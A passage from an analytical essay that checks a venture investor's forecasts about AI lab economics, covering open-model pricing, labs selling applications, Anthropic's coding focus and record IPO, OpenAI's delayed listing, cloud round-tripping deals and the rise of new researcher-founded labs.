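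Open models are also cheaper, though estimates of the saving vary widely. Alderson writes that companies hosting them generally charge less than 10% of the price of frontier models for the same amount of text. In July 2026 Tunguz calculated that the median open model near the frontier was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest roughly 90% cheaper. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs because they limit what closed labs can charge all customers, including those who never use an open model.

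Toews could accept nearly all of this, given what he wrote in 2023 about the importance of open models. The disagreement is about how much a lead of several months is worth. Lambert observed in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) that programmers have so far paid a large premium for the best coding agents. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he wrote that he expects bigger gaps in fields like law and healthcare, because much of the training material labs need isn't on the public web. Coding was easier to copy because so much code is freely available.

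The best reply to Toews is that his forecast assumes whoever sets the frontier will need to sell access to it, and some companies make their money in other ways. Nvidia is putting $26 billion into open-weight models, according to A Letter a Day, and it benefits when more people run AI on its chips, whoever built the model. It could in principle pay to develop a model that advances the frontier and then give it away. As of July 2026, no open model had ever taken a clear lead, according to Tunguz. Meta once seemed to be in a similar position to Nvidia and changed its mind, but a chip company has less reason than Meta to keep a good model to itself.

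## How the labs make money: applications, Anthropic's focus, share sales and consolidation

Unlike Nvidia and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to pay for their models. In December 2025 Toews described them as the fastest-growing and most capital-hungry companies that venture investors had ever backed. He cited the companies' own projections that Anthropic would burn close to $20 billion before it became profitable and that OpenAI would need roughly $150 billion before it started generating cash. He concluded that such companies had "no choice but to tap public capital markets", where they could sell shares and borrow on a larger scale.

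### Selling applications

A year earlier, in a forecast for 2025 that Radical Ventures excerpted, Toews had predicted that the labs would begin "moving up the stack", meaning that they would sell finished applications as well as access to their models. A software company that uses a lab's model through an API can often switch to a competitor's without much trouble. Toews expected applications to be "higher-margin, more differentiated and stickier".

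The move would also put the labs in competition with some of their most important customers. Toews named Perplexity in search, Cursor in coding, Sierra in customer service, Harvey in law and Clay in sales. Each would then be buying its most important input from a competitor. The conflict is unusually close at Sierra, because its co-founder Bret Taylor joined OpenAI's board in 2023.

Toews judged the forecast correct, and coding was his best evidence. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched Codex in May, and both products compete with Cursor. The rest of his case is weaker. He pointed out that ChatGPT, the main source of OpenAI's growth that year, is "after all, an application". But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022, so its success isn't evidence that the company changed direction in 2025. OpenAI had announced a hiring platform to compete with LinkedIn but had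 not launched it, and the legal, customer-support and sales products he mentioned were only rumours. Still, Claude Code and Codex are enough to support the forecast, which only required the labs to begin shifting their focus to applications.

The labs have since gone further. In September 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for banks and other financial firms, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also described a push into chip design and life sciences.

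Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, bought Cursor, so Toews's main example of a customer in conflict with the labs now belongs to a company that builds large models itself. According to a joking post quoted by Willison (2026), Cursor had become Grok Build by December 1, 2026. It is unclear whether competition from Claude Code and Codex pushed Cursor to sell.

No single customer brought in more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together brought in about 25%, according to Sacra. Losing Harvey or Sierra would therefore probably do Anthropic little damage, although losing several of its largest customers at once would hurt.

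The forecast fits Toews's view that the labs will neglect most specialised markets, if the labs mostly stick to markets as large as coding. But he himself listed law, customer service and sales among the areas where they would compete with their customers.

### Whether the labs will withdraw their APIs

A lab that sells applications may eventually have little reason to supply its competitors. On Effron's podcast in June 2026, Ari Morcos, the other guest, claimed that a shortage of computing power could lead labs to suspend their APIs entirely. The show's summary attributes this claim only to Morcos, and Toews is not known to have commented on it.

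The argument is presumably that a lab has to divide a limited supply of chips between training, its own products and outside customers. If chips run short, it can drop the outside customers without making its own products worse. But API customers also help pay for the next chips. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, up from around 70 cents at the end of 2025. That figure combines API sales with Anthropic's own applications, so it doesn't show how much API customers contribute. It suggests, though, that Anthropic would rather find more computing power than turn paying customers away.

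Some customers lost access in June 2026 for a different reason. According to a news summary from Radical Ventures, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its Mythos models, and non-American users could no longer reach them. Radical used the episode to promote Cohere, whose models customers can run on their own systems.

### The case for Anthropic

Toews attributes Anthropic's rise to its "maniacal focus". He writes in *5 More AI Predictions For The Year 2030* that Anthropic decided very early that coding was the most important use of AI, while OpenAI spread itself across video, consumer hardware, chips, robotics and more. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion about half a year later, mainly because of demand for AI coding.

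Anthropic's later filings support the number, showing revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. Others agree with Toews about the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributed the growth largely to business demand for Claude for coding, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's early focus on business customers.

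The contrast with OpenAI is less convincing. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion, more than twice Anthropic's, despite its side projects. Anthropic's surge came in the following six months. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but growth slowed to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because users disliked several of its new models. Estrada reported that OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July.

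Toews has also been inconsistent about chips. In his predictions for 2026, he expected many more AI companies to design their own, with the large labs among the first, and cited OpenAI's chip partnership with Broadcom as a promising example. About six months later, he listed chips among the ambitions that had distracted OpenAI. Anthropic is now moving into hardware too. Tully found that it used to rent everything but has begun buying chips and equipping data centers that other companies run.

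Focus clearly helped Anthropic, but the company also picked what turned out to be the first enormous business market for language models. A lab that focused just as hard on something else might have gained little.

Toews thinks Anthropic will now do the same in biology, and predicts that by 2030 it will be one of the world's "largest and most important life sciences companies". There is some reason to expect Anthropic to try, since he wrote in December 2025 that both it and OpenAI had invested heavily in products for particular industries, including life sciences. But that makes OpenAI a competitor, and it was still pushing into the field in September 2026.

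The main problem with the prediction is its size. Anthropic's growth has come from coding, and Toews's case for biology depends on where he expects the company to go next. The largest life sciences companies mostly sell patented medicines. To join them by 2030, Anthropic would have to sell an enormous amount of software to drug companies and researchers, or develop medicines itself, which usually takes many years of trials. It could more easily become important to biology without being one of the field's largest companies, if scientists everywhere came to rely on Claude.

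Another of his forecasts makes this one harder to believe. Toews predicted that in 2026 a large drug company would buy a leading start-up in AI protein design, partly to stop competitors from working with it. (Radical backs one such start-up, Nabla Bio.) He wrote that only "a handful of people" could build the best systems for designing new antibodies, and that many of them worked at a few start-ups. If drug companies buy those start-ups, Anthropic will find it harder to hire the people it needs, and its potential customers will have more expertise of their own.

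### Going public

Toews's first prediction for 2026 was "Anthropic will go public. OpenAI will not." Besides the need for capital, he expected pressure to go public from crossover investors, who would want to be able to sell their shares. These funds mainly buy listed shares but had also bought into both companies.

Both companies filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, so the second half of the forecast could have turned out wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus in October and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Its IPO was the largest in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

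OpenAI has delayed its IPO and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Sam Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public".

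The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI as of early December 2026. The figures for Anthropic's offering come from Anthropic (2026), and its valuation comes from *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). The amount OpenAI has raised comes from *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash needed, by the projections Toews cited | Close to $20 billion | Roughly $150 billion |
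| Status | Public since November 19 | Private |
| Latest fundraising | $93.5 billion IPO, plus $26 billion from chip and cloud companies | About $11 billion of a round of up to $20 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at its debut | $1.25 trillion |

Toews was right about Anthropic and almost certainly about OpenAI. Unlike many of his successful forecasts, this one is easy for anyone to check.

His reasoning holds up less well, because Anthropic was not running out of money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion, half of the $20 billion Toews mentioned. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It reported an $80 billion loss for those six months, but most of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares,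 and the notes rose in value as the company did. A similar charge explains $34 billion of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

Anthropic does need money for computing power it has already promised to buy. Tully added up $630 billion of contracts, about $441 billion of which Anthropic can't cancel. That is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. So Toews was right that Anthropic needed a great deal of capital, but the projected losses he cited were a poor guide to how much.

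OpenAI's fundraising supports Toews better. EconoTimes reported that in September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Anthropic's share sales in November brought in about ten times as much as OpenAI had raised by early that month. OpenAI's difficulty might mean that private investors were reaching their limit, or only that they preferred Anthropic, which had raised $65 billion from them in May.

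His argument also does not explain why OpenAI would stay private. By his figures, OpenAI needed more than seven times as much money as Anthropic, so it should have been in more of a hurry to go public. The excerpts Radical published give no other reason to expect it to wait.

Public investors will also have to judge how long AI chips last. Toews predicted that depreciation schedules, which spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, would become critically important in 2026. If a company buys $10 billion of chips, its profits fall by $2 billion a year if it spreads the cost evenly over five years, or $5 billion a year over two. A company that chooses five years and finds the chips nearly worthless after two has to write off the remaining $6 billion at once. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, so depreciation has barely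 affected it yet, but it will matter more as Anthropic buys its own chips.

### Consolidation and the new labs

At the end of 2023, Toews predicted that the high cost of AI would force one of the weaker companies, Stability AI, to shut down in 2024. He called the company, known for its image generator Stable Diffusion, a "slow-motion trainwreck". Its investors were pressing for change, and it had reportedly looked for a buyer but found little interest. The company survived, and Toews marked the forecast wrong.

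He also predicted that in 2024 regulators would challenge cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups. In the excerpts published by Radical Ventures, he gave an example of the problem, which is known as round-tripping. A cloud company invests $100 million in a start-up, which guarantees to spend the money on the investor's cloud services. The cloud company then gets its own money back and reports it as revenue. Toews expected the Securities and Exchange Commission to look much harder at such deals, and their number and size to "drop dramatically" as a result.

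Toews marked this forecast right. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* offers some outside support, as it also lists regulatory scrutiny of AI partnerships among its own successful predictions. But such scrutiny doesn't have to involve accounting, which was his main concern. The predicted drop in deals mattered most to the labs, and if it happened at all, it did not last. Amazon has since invested $50 billion in OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO, and all seven sell computing power, chips or parts for them.

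But round-tripping can't pay for most of Anthropic's plans. Even if Anthropic handed the whole $26 billion back to its suppliers, the money would cover only about 4% of the contracts Tully counted. Customers and other investors will have to provide most of the rest.

While the leading labs have grown, investors have also funded many new ones. Toews's colleagues Aaron Rosenberg and Rich Kotite counted more than 40 researcher-founded labs that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024, according to Radical Ventures. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, raised $1 billion within four months. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had published no plan for what it would build. Rosenberg and Kotite see this as proof that new companies, not just established ones, can now aim for the frontier.

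The new labs have raised roughly $1 billion each on average, while Anthropic raised 65 times that in a single private round. That is enough money to try unusual ideas, but probably too little for most of them to build a model on the scale of the leaders'. The number of new labs therefore doesn't contradict Toews's remark to Hg that only three true frontier labs remain in the West.

A small lab could still influence the large ones without matching their spending. Toews predicted that details of SSI's research would leak in 2026 and that the big labs would change their research plans in response. He argued that following is safer than leading when it comes to open models. If the same is true here, the big labs might gain more from SSI's discovery than SSI does.

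### Google DeepMind

Toews has said very little about Google DeepMind. None of his annual predictions for 2024, 2025 or 2026 is about it, although he included it in the top tier when he spoke to Hg. Effron's June podcast covered why Google's "structural advantages" were intact even though it had fallen behind on coding, but it is unclear from the summary who made that argument.

His account of lab economics nevertheless implies that Google is in a strong position. Google is already a public company with large profits. It also designs its own AI chips, and Toews lists it among the few companies whose chips run nearly all of the world's AI. As an Anthropic shareholder, it can also profit when that competitor does well. But Google's profits don't cover everything it wants to build, and in June 2026 it announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI. Axios saw the plan as a particular threat to Anthropic's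 lead.
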